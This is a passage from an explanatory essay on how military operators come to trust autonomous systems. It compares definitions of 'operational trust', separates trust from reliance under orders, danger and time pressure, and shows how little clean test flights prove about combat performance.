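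Tschan and colleagues proposed that people would trust a machine more readily if they trained it themselves from the start. Their generic program records what a person does on a job and why, then compares this with what an AI model would do. To demonstrate it, they had a machine play Little Red Riding Hood, who has to recognise a wolf by its big ears, eyes and teeth and then choose to run away. In a demonstration with photographs, the human labels a dog as a collie, while the machine rates Shetland sheepdog as more likely. A coordinator can then see which part of the picture each focused on and decide whether to retrain the model.

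This could plausibly help users learn a machine's weaknesses, much as Wood's handlers would. But the slides describe an early prototype with the lowest level of autonomy, and they include no measurements of trust.

### After the summit

A year after the summit, *Designing for Trust* (2023), a conference paper by Rigsbee and colleagues, took up the search for numerical measures. Its abstract describes a human-centred approach to begin identifying metrics of operational trust in mission autonomy, but does not define the term. The reference list includes many works on brainstorming and interpreting the results, which suggests that the approach resembled the one at Purdue. Sarah Rigsbee, of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, had been on the summit's organising committee.

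The same list includes Blatt's paper and a 2022 presentation of OPTIMA by Riddick, so researchers close to the initiative knew about the 2004 concept by 2023. The Pentagon may have taken the name from Blatt, but a citation a year after the launch doesn't prove it. "Operational" is such a common word in the armed forces that someone could easily have coined the term again independently.

OPTIMA's later history is less clear. The National Security Innovation Network said that officials would brief others in the department on the summit's findings, and Tschan and colleagues' slides show that some funding went to a contractor. Neither source shows whether the department adopted the research plan or agreed on a measure of trust.

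Part of the phrase is still in use. In *RITA Reflections* (2026), published by Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy in Washington, senior scientist Anaiya Reliford lists the institute's subjects as "trust in mission autonomy", collaboration between platforms, and human-machine teaming. She doesn't mention OPTIMA, so the shared wording could be inherited or a coincidence. She emphasizes training systems in many environments, because a system developed only under ideal conditions may fail in worse ones. Such training is a way to make a system more trustworthy, but it doesn't explain how operators would know that the system is trustworthy.

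### Operational trust at sea

Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft came to the term through their work on maritime human factors at the Western Norway University of Applied Sciences. Their paper, *Designing for trustworthiness, training for trust* (2022), appeared in a Royal Norwegian Naval Academy volume from the ErgoShip 2021 conference. It draws on three workshops and a series of interviews, held between 2018 and 2021, with 70 experts from shipping companies, manufacturers, regulators, insurers, a seafarers' union federation and universities.

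Nobody asked them directly about trust. The sessions dealt with safety and cyber security, law, skills and the design of jobs, but trust kept coming up. Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft sorted the remarks into four groups:

- **Operational trust** concerns people working with an intelligent ship system: whether they understand what it is doing, and what happens when control passes between them.
- **Trustworthiness** is a property of the technology and is close to reliability.
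- **Organisational trust** concerns employers, leaders and colleagues.
- **Technology acceptance** concerns users and the wider public, who may want autonomous ships to be at least as safe as ordinary ones.

Most of the remarks about operational trust concern handovers. One expert described a ship that a person steers by hand when docking and an autopilot steers in transit, and asked how the crew could stay involved as the level of automation changes. Another thought the computer should explain the situation and its problem to whoever is taking over, as a second officer does at the end of a watch. Others wondered whether a seafarer would trust a machine more if it spoke to him in Urdu or Chinese, and whether it would matter that the machine was translating.

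These concerns fit the patrol well. When the wingman moves east, the pilot needs a briefing like the second officer's, telling her that the radar is on, that the western end is now poorly covered, and that she must decide whether to accept that.

Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft use "operational trust" much more narrowly than Blatt does. She includes trust in commanders, peers and procedures, most of which they would class as organisational. One of their experts worried about remote operators who have to work with people they have never met, and said "it's like calling 911". Thud has this problem with his controller. Blatt would call it a problem of operational trust, while Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft place it under "instant teams", within organisational trust.

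The separation is useful because the remedies differ. A clearer display may help a seafarer work with the software, but it won't help one who thinks the company would ignore his safety complaints. One expert had been on a ship whose crew never switched on the automation because they believed the shipyard had wired it badly. They distrusted both the machine and whoever had built and accepted it, so a real case can fall into two categories even when the categories are clear.

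Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft are not entirely consistent. Their results section discusses over-trust and under-trust as part of trustworthiness, but their discussion section describes operational trust as the scale on which people should avoid both extremes. They never formally define operational trust. The closest they come is treating trust in an operational context as something that influences decisions and a system's ability to stay in control. Their evidence shows that people in the industry worry about these issues, but it was not designed to show how much seafarers trust any particular ship. They conclude that design and training should calibrate trust, not simply raise it.

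### Mutual trust in mission command

Armed forces already use the word "trust" officially to describe trust in people, as part of mission command. In this approach, superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. It goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command. The US Army sets out its version in the publication ADP 6-0.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compare the principles of mission command in NATO and five Western countries. They list mutual trust for all of them except New Zealand. The US Army's list, which they take from Bunker (2020), also includes competence, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They summarise mutual trust as shared confidence based on demonstrated reliability and competence. Commanders and the people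 under their command must trust each other.

Blatt also wanted commanders and subordinates to trust each other, but her definition doesn't require trust to be mutual. It also covers radios and procedures, where trust can only go one way.

Hepworth and colleagues include a column, again based on Bunker, on whether each principle could apply to a machine. The answer is yes for competence and risk acceptance, and "Yes and No" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative, depending on the context. Only mutual trust gets a plain no. A commander may become confident in what a machine does, but the machine has no experiences or beliefs to share with the commander.

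That is awkward for their own proposal, which is that commanders should give machines authority much as they do human subordinates, by stating an intent and letting the machine act within it. Australian doctrine, which they draw on most, treats trust between commanders and subordinates as necessary for initiative. For machines, however, they use a definition of trust as confidence in a system's reliability when people use it as intended. The chapter therefore applies a different kind of trust to machines than to the human subordinates they would replace.

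The machine's lack of trust in its commander may matter less than it seems to. A lieutenant needs to trust his commander because he could otherwise be afraid to act. If he expects punishment for an honest mistake, he will ask permission before leaving the patrol track, and the commander will lose the speed that mission command was supposed to provide. Software doesn't hold back out of fear. The commander's loss is harder, because she can't count on the machine to understand why she wanted the area covered when something happens that she didn't foresee in her instructions.

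### Two definitions for designers

Designers of autonomous vehicles have tended to want a more practical definition of trust. In *A Heuristic-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2015), Jackson, Vincent and colleagues at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering laboratory, used the working definition "adoption of and reliance on the system". In their definition, adoption is whether the operator is willing to use the system, and reliance is whether the operator is willing to depend on it for mission-critical tasks.

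The explanation is better than the definition because it covers willingness as well as acts. An evaluator who used only the definition would count a pilot as trusting her wingman even if she flew with that kind only because her squadron had received no other.

The definition was part of a project to produce design guidelines from earlier research and a study of operators. The systems studied included the Fire Scout and X-47B uncrewed aircraft and a guided parachute drop. One guideline was that operators should be able to see the system's reasons. For example, a planning display would follow it by showing the terrain and lines of sight that shaped a route, rather than hiding those constraints. Evaluators would rate the severity of each departure from a guideline by its frequency, impact and persistence. A problem that occurred once or twice an hour and scored 3 out of 4 for impact would have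 a severity of 2 at the lowest level of persistence and 3 at the next. Jackson and colleagues still had to validate the guidelines, so a low severity score did not yet show that operators would trust the system appropriately.

Hobbs and colleagues built a longer scale for spacecraft. They rate a system separately for its technical readiness and for trust, each from 1 to 9. High trust in an unready system is over-confidence, and low trust in a ready one is under-confidence. The trust levels move from the people who make the system to the people who use it:

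| Trust level | Who has to find the system's performance acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer, who must also understand it at level 2 |
| 3–4 | A tester, across several conditions at level 4 |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in an operational one |
| 8 | An operator across several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators, across several conditions |

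From level 2 upwards, they must also understand the performance, meaning that it seems traceable and logical to them. The scale is useful for spotting gaps. In the squadron, the pilot trusts the wingmen at what looks like level 7, but the software may not qualify for level 4 because the tester has not yet tried the wingmen under jamming.

Level 9 is a peculiar goal, though, because it requires universal acceptance. One stubborn operator could keep a good system at level 8, and a community that accepted a system for bad reasons would seem to satisfy level 9. The separate readiness scale is supposed to guard against the second problem. The levels also don't fully match the definition of trust they are based on. Hobbs and colleagues treat trust as a decision about willingness to be vulnerable, but an operator could find a wingman's performance acceptable and understandable without being willing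 to risk an infantry company on it.

### Rules that can work without the word

Regulators may not need to settle any of this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, and the definition that Hepworth and colleagues quote from its 2023 version depends on whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An official can apply that test by looking at what the weapon does, whether or not its operator trusts it.

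An inspector could also check compliance with the requirements of Britain's JSP 936 on staff, understandable systems and assessment without asking anyone about trust. Either document may still define trust elsewhere. But these requirements show that rules about machines, training and evidence can do some of what people expect from "operational trust", and such rules are easier to enforce than a state of mind.

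### The sources compared

None of the texts that use the phrase "operational trust" is binding. Official doctrine has more authority, but it describes trust between people. The most careful definitions of trust in machines are in proposals and research papers, which commanders don't have to follow.

| Source | Trustor | Trustee | Setting | What trust means | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
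| Blatt | Everyone in an operation | People, equipment, information and procedures | Networked forces | A bet on what one can't control; "operational" when the mission requires it | Argument, an invented pilot and one near miss | Student paper with a disclaimer that the views are the author's |
| OPTIMA, as described by Tschan and colleagues | Warfighters, and perhaps machines | Autonomous systems | Contested battlefields and space | A measurable, auditable battlefield asset | Early prototype, with no trust results | Contractor's slides, with Pentagon funding |
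| *Designing for Trust* | People in complex operations | Autonomous systems | Mission autonomy | No definition in the abstract | A method for finding metrics | Refereed conference paper |
| Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft | Seafarers and remote operators | Intelligent ship systems | Autonomous shipping | An influence on decisions and on staying in control | Workshops and interviews with 70 experts | Research paper |
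| Mission command, as summarised by Hepworth and colleagues | Commanders and subordinates | Each other | Military command | Shared confidence based on reliability and competence | Comparison of national principles | Official doctrine, here at second hand |
| Jackson and colleagues | Operators | Uncrewed aircraft and guided airdrops | Military missions | Adoption of and reliance on the system | Literature review and operator study | Laboratory's conference slides |
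| Hobbs and colleagues | Designers, testers and operators | Autonomous spacecraft | Space missions | Willingness to be vulnerable, graded by acceptance and understanding | Literature review and a hypothetical docking mission | Proposal from a working group of three US agencies |

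## What do danger, orders and time pressure do to an operator's trust?

A pilot who leaves the northern box to her wingman may trust it. Or she may be obeying an order, have nobody else to watch the north, be too busy to think about it, or expect to die if she doesn't turn east. In combat, several of these pressures often occur at once. Other people can see that she relied on the wingman but not why, so they can easily mistake the effect of pressure for trust.

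| Pressure | Effect on her trust | Effect on her reliance |
|---|---|---|
| An order to use the wingman | None, unless she takes the order as evidence that the wingman is good | Usually raises it, though she may obey and still check constantly |
| No better alternative | None | Raises it |
| Little time or attention | Little at first, but she may miss evidence that should change it | Usually raises it |
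| Danger to herself | Uncertain | Raises it if delegating is her best chance of survival |
| Responsibility for other people's lives | Uncertain | Lowers it if the wingman's failure could kill them |

### When the alternative gets worse

With the earlier payoffs (10 points for a successful patrol, −40 for a failure and 2 for watching the north herself), the pilot's threshold for delegating was 0.84. Now suppose the unknown contacts in the east turn out to be enemy fighters heading for her. If she keeps watching the north, they will probably shoot her down, so the alternative is worth −20. The threshold becomes:

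p ≥ (−20 + 40) / (10 + 40) = 0.40

A pilot who puts the wingman's chance of success at 0.70 would have kept the north to herself before, but should now delegate it, because losing 5 points on average is better than losing 20. Her opinion of the wingman hasn't changed, so a researcher who counted only how often she delegated would wrongly report that her trust had risen.

She is now more willing to be vulnerable to the wingman, but she doesn't trust it more by the standard definition, which bases that willingness on what she expects of the trustee. She expects exactly what she did before. If her trust had grown, it would remain after the fighters left. But if they turned for home, the alternative would be worth 2 again and she should take the north back.

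### Compelled reliance

An order has much the same effect as the fighters, because it makes refusing worse for the pilot. If punishment and lost promotion would take 22 points off the value of her alternative, it falls from 2 to −20 and the threshold is again 0.40.

The order may lower the threshold further by taking some of the blame off her. Suppose her commander accepts responsibility for any failure, and 10 of the 40 points she stands to lose come from the inquiry that would follow. Her own loss falls to 30 and the threshold to (−20 + 30) / (10 + 30), or 0.25, although the infantry are in as much danger as before.

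Orders can also affect trust itself. The pilot may reason that her commander has seen test results that she hasn't, and so trust the wingman more. That would be sensible if commanders order the use of good equipment more often than bad. She would learn much less from the order if she thought the commander needed to show that an expensive programme was working.

Suppose a squadron's pilots are ordered to fly with an autonomous wingman, and all of them obey. One pilot would have used it anyway. Another uses it only because refusing would end her career. A third assigns it an area, as ordered, but checks its track every ten seconds, so she hardly relies on it. The squadron's records would show only that all three flew with the wingman. To find out who trusts it, the commander could make it optional on some training flights and see who still used it and how often they checked it.

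Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, points out that the chain of command doesn't guarantee troops will trust AI. He adds that military equipment can achieve less than it could when users distrust it, for example because they take longer to approve targets. An air force that forces its pilots to use the wingman may therefore get less from it than someone reading the flight records would expect.

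Being forced to rely on a system isn't the trust that Blatt thought missions require, but it can lead to real trust. It gives sceptics experience they would otherwise have avoided, which lets them find out whether they were right not to delegate.

### The survey of ground controllers

In 2018, researchers and drone crews argued publicly over whether American troops trusted drones. Much of the argument was about the difference between what people prefer and what they use. The drones were Predators and Reapers, which people fly remotely, so the dispute was not about mission autonomy, but it is still some of the best evidence on how people choose aircraft when lives depend on the choice.

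Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, describe a survey experiment with about 450 US troops who help direct air strikes near friendly forces. They included joint terminal attack controllers, who are certified to control the strikes, and joint fires observers, who supply targeting information. Between 2014 and early 2015, they said whether they would prefer crewed or uncrewed aircraft in hypothetical situations.

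Almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. The figure was 63% when both the aircrew and the troops on the ground faced high risk. Some respondents may have been reluctant to put a pilot's life at risk too, though the situations could have differed in other ways. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft built to support ground troops, than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

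Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can do the mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use it. They wanted to find how much confidence it takes to produce trust but could not, perhaps because confidence was still too low.

Respondents who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who had not, and neither did those who had controlled armed drones in combat. On average, only 20% of the strikes or practice strikes that respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Those with an above-average share liked drones slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.308).

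The evidence that personal contact matters was somewhat stronger but still weak. Controllers had met the crew beforehand for 12% of crewed flights and 6% of uncrewed ones, and had spoken to them by phone for 30% of crewed flights and 13% of uncrewed ones. Among respondents with more than average contact with drone crews, support for drones doubled, as did the share with no preference, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1146). Experience and contact may matter, but these results do not show that they do.

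### What the drone crews replied

Anderson, Blair and colleagues replied in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018) that combat records contradicted the survey. Several of them had flown Predators or Reapers, so they knew the work firsthand and had an interest in its reputation.

The US Air Force's main Predator and Reaper wing averaged 1,576 strikes a year in 2014 and 2015, and attack controllers directed most of them. In the fighting around Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning so near to friendly forces that the ground commander had to give explicit permission. Some landed within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired over 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of all coalition air strikes.

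If trust means willingness to use an aircraft, as Macdonald and Schneider defined it, these figures don't show that troops didn't trust drones. The survey asked about preference, and a controller may prefer one kind of aircraft but be willing to use both. Even a figure of 90% would be compatible with widespread willingness to use drones.

The drones' share of strikes rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016, as more crewed fighters arrived. Anderson and colleagues argued that this share should have levelled off or fallen if controllers had used drones only because nothing else was available.

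The fighting moved into cities during the same period, which weakens that argument. Anderson and colleagues themselves explain that even the smallest guided bombs fighters usually carried could kill friendly troops 30 metres from the enemy, while a Reaper's missile had a much smaller warhead. More fighters overhead would not have given a controller a better way to hit one man in an alley. The Reaper may have been the best choice for that task, even for a controller who would have preferred a pilot overhead with an equally small missile.

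The strike figures also don't show who was in danger. In Raqqa, for example, Predators and Reapers supported allied forces fighting from block to block. A controller who approved a strike there may have been risking allies' lives more than his own. He might have felt that responsibility keenly, but being responsible for others is a different kind of vulnerability from being within 25 metres of the target himself.

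Their criticisms of the survey method are stronger. Macdonald and Schneider used snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit others they know, so the sample may have contained clusters of friends with similar views. The sample also included observers who aren't certified to control strikes. Roughly half of the Marine Corps' controllers also crewed manned aircraft and might favour them for that reason. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, add that many respondents probably had little chance to work with armed drones, and that the question about the A-10 may have measured affection for a familiar aircraft.

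Low trust may also have been justified at one time. Anderson and colleagues report that, since 2001, Predator crews had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews. Poor radios and limited weapons had also been problems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) noted that a drone pilot has a "soda straw" view, seeing part of the battlefield in great detail but lacking the wider view from a cockpit. A controller who knew all this and preferred a crewed aircraft might have had well-calibrated trust.

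### Does it help if the pilot could die?

Some controllers wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who shared their danger. Askonas and Howard think sharing the danger makes a pilot less likely to come to their aid. One controller had said that if aircraft "are afraid, they won't come", but a remote crew can ignore enemy fire because it risks only the aircraft.

Both views could be right, since shared danger may make one pilot more careful with the troops below and make another leave early. The wingman in the patrol case has no pilot on board, and its software can't be afraid. It still moved east to protect the aircraft, because its engineers had built in some of the behaviour that fear would cause in a pilot.

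Anderson and colleagues also object to using the survey to predict how people will work with autonomous machines. A controller who calls a Reaper speaks to its crew over the radio, as he would to a fighter pilot, so he is mainly trusting people. He can ask the crew what they see and judge whether they sound sure. A pilot with an autonomous wingman can judge it only by its messages and its track.

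### Seconds to decide

Operators with very little time may accept a machine's judgement without checking it. The usual example is the Patriot, a highly automated US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units misclassified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. They shot down both aircraft, killing three people. Their nine other engagements were successful defences against ballistic missiles.

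*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that Army investigators identified automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgement to a machine, as a factor. The operators retained the final decision to fire but accepted the automated radar systems' information. The investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community.

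Time pressure makes it difficult to infer trust from the decision to fire. Let p be the crew's estimate of the chance that an approaching object really is a missile. If they hold fire and it is a missile, they lose D. If they fire and it is a friendly aircraft, they lose F. Firing then costs (1 − p)F on average, and holding fire costs pD. Firing costs no more than waiting if:

p ≥ F / (D + F)

If the crew think the two losses are equally bad, they should fire when p is at least one half. If being hit would be twice as bad, the threshold falls to one third. A crew who expect a missile within seconds may therefore fire while doubting the machine. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the crew fired on the Tornado under self-defence rules, which suggests they thought they were in danger.

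Missiles were also far rarer than friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter in the first thirty days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the system had detected all nine attacks and mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false alarms, so only about 69% of its alarms would have been correct.

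By the formula, a crew who knew that figure and had no time to check should still have fired if the two losses were equal, even though about three in ten of their targets would have been friendly. A crew whose trust was perfectly calibrated could therefore have shot down a friendly aircraft, so the two shootdowns alone can't prove that the crews trusted the system too much. The investigators' finding is persuasive because it also drew on the attitudes of the wider Patriot community.

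Trust was not the only problem. The Cove describes several failures that together caused the loss of the Tornado, and CNAS's *Patriot Wars* attributes both incidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Telling crews to be more sceptical would have done little if they had no other way to identify the aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that Patriot operators later began training on similar scenarios to learn when to question the automation.

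In December 2024, a US Navy ship's crew mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*. The mistake resembles those of 2003, but by itself it doesn't show how much the crew trusted their equipment.

People have shown automation bias in controlled experiments where no one was in danger. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulations in which participants used very good but imperfect automation. The participants tended to miss problems the automation didn't flag, and to follow its advice even when their training suggested the aircraft might be at risk. A shortage of time could make this bias harder to correct.

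*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a brief introduction to a system could make new operators rely on it too much. But most participants weren't soldiers, and nobody could die if they got the answer wrong.

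### Overloaded pilots

Time pressure on the CCA pilot comes from the amount of information as well as the speed of the enemy. Lieutenant General Cropsey told a conference in December 2026 that the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, according to Trevithick. He compared the solution to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He said the design probably isn't finished if a decision isn't largely intuitive for someone in combat.

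A simple display would help an overloaded pilot, but it could also hide information that should make her hesitate. A green box labelled "north covered" is easy to read, but it would be dangerously wrong when the wingman moves away from the western end. The display needs to keep routine information simple while making any gap in coverage obvious.

Hobbs and colleagues noted that operators may depend on automation they don't trust when they are very busy, so workload can increase reliance on an autonomous wingman. But when researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about the biggest barrier to trusting such an aircraft, the pilots' top concern was that it would add work to an already busy cockpit. They also worried about its reliability, its ability to adapt, and the lack of a human decision-maker on board.

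Those pilots were discussing a concept they had read about, and the question assumed there would be a barrier. Their answer still makes sense, because assigning the wingman a task takes attention before it saves any. If the pilot needs two minutes to enter a patrol area, she may do without the wingman when the fighters appear, even if she trusts it completely. Time pressure would then reduce her reliance on it, and the remedy would be a faster way to give orders.

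Lack of attention also affects how trust changes. The pilot may know that jamming makes the wingman unreliable but be too busy to notice that the jamming has begun, so she behaves as if she knew nothing about it. Afterwards, she may not remember the flight well enough to learn from it.

### Trust before the emergency

Operators sometimes have to decide whether to trust a system before they are in danger, because they won't have time later. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, said trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond to a threat. He would like people to begin "in the loop", approving the system's actions, and eventually to start the process and step outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in that trust, but he is right that an operator can't investigate an unfamiliar weapon while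 a swarm of drones is approaching.

Fighter pilots already make this kind of decision with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. When the system calculates that a fighter is about to hit the ground, it takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot may be unconscious from the forces of a hard turn, or may not have noticed the ground approaching. In either case, she can't weigh the evidence about the system at that moment, but she already accepted her vulnerability to it by flying with it switched on.

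If a pilot would otherwise certainly hit the ground, her alternative to relying on the system is as bad as the system failing. In the formula, A equals −L, so the threshold is zero, and any chance of a successful recovery is worth taking. Unnecessary recoveries are the harder problem. An unnecessary recovery could make a pilot who is flying low to avoid enemy radar climb into its view, so she has to trust the system not to act when it shouldn't.

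Field research on pilots' trust in the system fits this account. Trust depended on whether the system performed reliably, but also on whether it interfered with flying and fighting. Pilots wanted to understand its behaviour and see a good reason for having it, and familiarity mattered too. They had similar concerns about a proposed system for preventing mid-air collisions, fearing that it would stop them from deliberately flying close to other aircraft, especially in a dogfight. But they saw its value as a last resort if it were very reliable and rarely interfered.

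The patrol is less clear-cut than a dive towards the ground, because the pilot could take the north back and might be right to do so. She could still make part of the decision before take-off by setting how large a gap she would accept, how long it could last, and when the wingman should interrupt her. During the fight, she would then only need to notice an alarm rather than work out again how far to trust the software.

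### Danger and responsibility

It seems natural to expect that danger makes people less willing to depend on a machine, but the threshold could move in either direction. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the highest chance of failure that the pilot should accept:

1 − p = (G − A) / (G + L)

The top of the fraction is the difference between success and her alternative, and the bottom is the difference between success and failure. In the original valley example these were 8 and 50, so she should have accepted a failure chance of up to 0.16. If greater danger doubled both differences, to 16 and 100, the limit would still be 0.16.

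Fear for her own life therefore pushes the pilot towards delegating, while responsibility for the infantry pushes her away from it. Enemy fighters that threaten her make her alternative worse, which lowers the required chance of success to 0.40. If the fighters stay away but a failure in the north would now kill many more infantry, the loss might rise from 40 to 90 points. With an alternative worth 2, the required chance would then rise from 0.84 to 0.92. If both happened at once, the required chance would be 0.70.

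Officers' stated trust in AI depends partly on how responsibility is divided between people and the machine. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior US officers at two war colleges. Each read nine randomised scenarios in which American forces used a new AI-enabled technology in a hypothetical war, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal strikes autonomously. It was higher when people supervised the system, and when the system rarely misidentified targets, protected friendly forces and caused few civilian deaths.

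One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems for which no human could be held accountable. Another would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. In the 1995 model's terms, these officers were partly describing how much risk they perceived and how much they would tolerate. A single rating of "trust" combines these judgments about risk with their opinion of the technology, so the experiment can't show that responsibility made them think the technology would work less well.

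Lushenko then gave the survey to almost 500 officer cadets. They were more willing than the senior officers to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Cadets may be more comfortable with technology, or may have thought less about answering for a mistaken strike. Neither group was a representative sample of the US military.

Simulated danger can affect trust quite differently from imagined responsibility. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had people follow a guide robot to a room in an office building. They then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had just seen it guide them badly and they could all have left the way they had come in.

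This is worrying for anyone who expects people to abandon an unreliable machine in an emergency. However, following the robot was an act of reliance, which participants could have had various reasons for. Some may have assumed that an emergency robot knew about a closer exit. Others may have guessed that university researchers wouldn't lead them into a fire, in which case they were trusting the researchers. A soldier whose robot has just failed can't count on researchers to keep them out of danger.

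Pekarev, Värno and Talves reviewed 42 peer-reviewed articles on trust in military autonomy, and they contend that trust is a fundamental factor in how effective operations are in high-stress environments. Their review may not have been peer-reviewed itself. Its identifier names no journal and leads to the Open Science Framework, where researchers can upload work without a journal's approval.

Its abstract includes no comparison of high-stress and low-stress settings to support the claim. The findings it describes link trust to reliability, transparency and users' experience, which could matter just as much in a quiet office. To show that trust determines effectiveness under stress, researchers would have to compare operators who trust a system to different degrees but face similar danger and have similar equipment, orders and alternatives. Otherwise, good equipment might explain both a unit's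 trust and its performance.

### Real danger and simulated danger

The evidence on trust and danger comes from settings that exposed people to very different losses:

| Evidence | Danger when people acted or answered | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes described by Anderson and colleagues | Real, mainly for forces on the ground | Which aircraft attacked, and how close to friendly forces |
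| Patriot shootdowns | Real, in a war with missile attacks | Decisions to fire, and investigators' later findings about attitudes |
| Ground-collision research | None during interviews, though the pilots flew real fighters | Pilots' reasons for trust and distrust |
| Survey by Macdonald and Schneider | Hypothetical | Preferences between aircraft |
| Experiments by Lushenko | Hypothetical | Ratings of trust |
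| Robinette and colleagues | Simulated fire | Whether people followed a robot |
| Horowitz and Kahn | None | Identifications of aircraft, with advice |

The studies with real danger mostly record what people did, while most of those that asked about trust put nobody at risk. Strike records therefore don't show whether a controller was confident or desperate, and an officer who rates his trust in a classroom may act differently under fire.

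A squadron could separate trust from reliance more directly in a simulator. Before each flight, pilots would estimate the wingman's chance of holding the north. Instructors would then vary the threat in the east without changing the wingman. If pilots delegated more when the fighters appeared but gave the same estimates afterwards, their reliance would have increased without an increase in trust. The test wouldn't reproduce real danger, though, because pilots would know that the fighters couldn't kill them.

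## Why is trust earned in tests and civilian use a weak guide in combat?

Suppose an autonomous wingman flies sixty practice patrols and never leaves a dangerous gap. A pilot who learns this will probably trust the software more, and she should. But the failure rate could still be higher than she might think, and the upper limit implied by the tests holds only if the enemy behaves as the testers did.

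### What sixty clean flights show

Let p be the chance that the software fails on any one patrol. If the flights are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another no more or less likely, and conditions stay constant, the chance of sixty successes in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give such a clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

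The true failure rate could be zero, but the flights alone can't rule out a rate as high as about 4.9%. That upper limit rises quickly when fewer flights are relevant. Suppose the testers flew only ten of the sixty flights under jamming, and engineers updated the software after flight 45, so that only three of the fifteen flights with the new software were jammed.

| Clean flights that count | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
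|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 4.9% |
| Latest software | 15 | 18% |
| Under jamming | 10 | 26% |
| Latest software under jamming | 3 | 63% |

With the payoffs used earlier for the valley, the pilot should accept a failure chance of at most 16%. The full record meets that standard easily, but the ten jammed flights don't. The testers would need eighteen flights under jamming with no failures, or twenty-eight with one failure.

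Repeated flights can also be less informative than they look. If the testers flew six patrol plans ten times each, and the software always reacted to a given plan in the same way, the sixty flights would cover only six situations. Even if those six were a random sample of possible patrols, the bound would be 39%.

Engineers can also inspect the code and simulate a hundred thousand patrols in the time it takes to fly one. These checks may rule out many failures, but a simulation relies on a model of the enemy's jammer, and the real jammer may work differently.

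### Conditions missing from the tests

US law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment suits combat use by typical military users. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, quotes this definition and recommends testing systems in conditions that match those of their use. It also accepts that nobody can test every case.

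CCA tests have so far been much less demanding than combat. The Vengeance fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). A digital target can behave only in ways its programmers anticipated.

It can also be hard to tell which missing conditions matter. Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, gives an example in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). A pilot with twenty years' experience of supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to fly stealth bombing missions in a B-2. By contrast, software trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support task in an area of another shape. The software's operator may therefore use sixty patrols over a rectangular area to predict how it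 will perform over an L-shaped one, even though the new shape makes it a new problem for the software.

Cools and Maathuis found the same concern in the research they reviewed, which describes AI systems as "brittle" when a task differs even slightly from what designers intended. They add that no one can fully guarantee a weapon's reliability, because its subsystems can interact unpredictably.

ARLIS proposes choosing test data strategically, by looking for anomalies and changes in the environment. For the wingman, testers may learn more from a few flights in which the area changes shape or a second radar appears than from fifty more calm patrols.

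### An enemy who chooses the conditions

So far, the missing conditions could be accidents. In war, somebody is looking for them.

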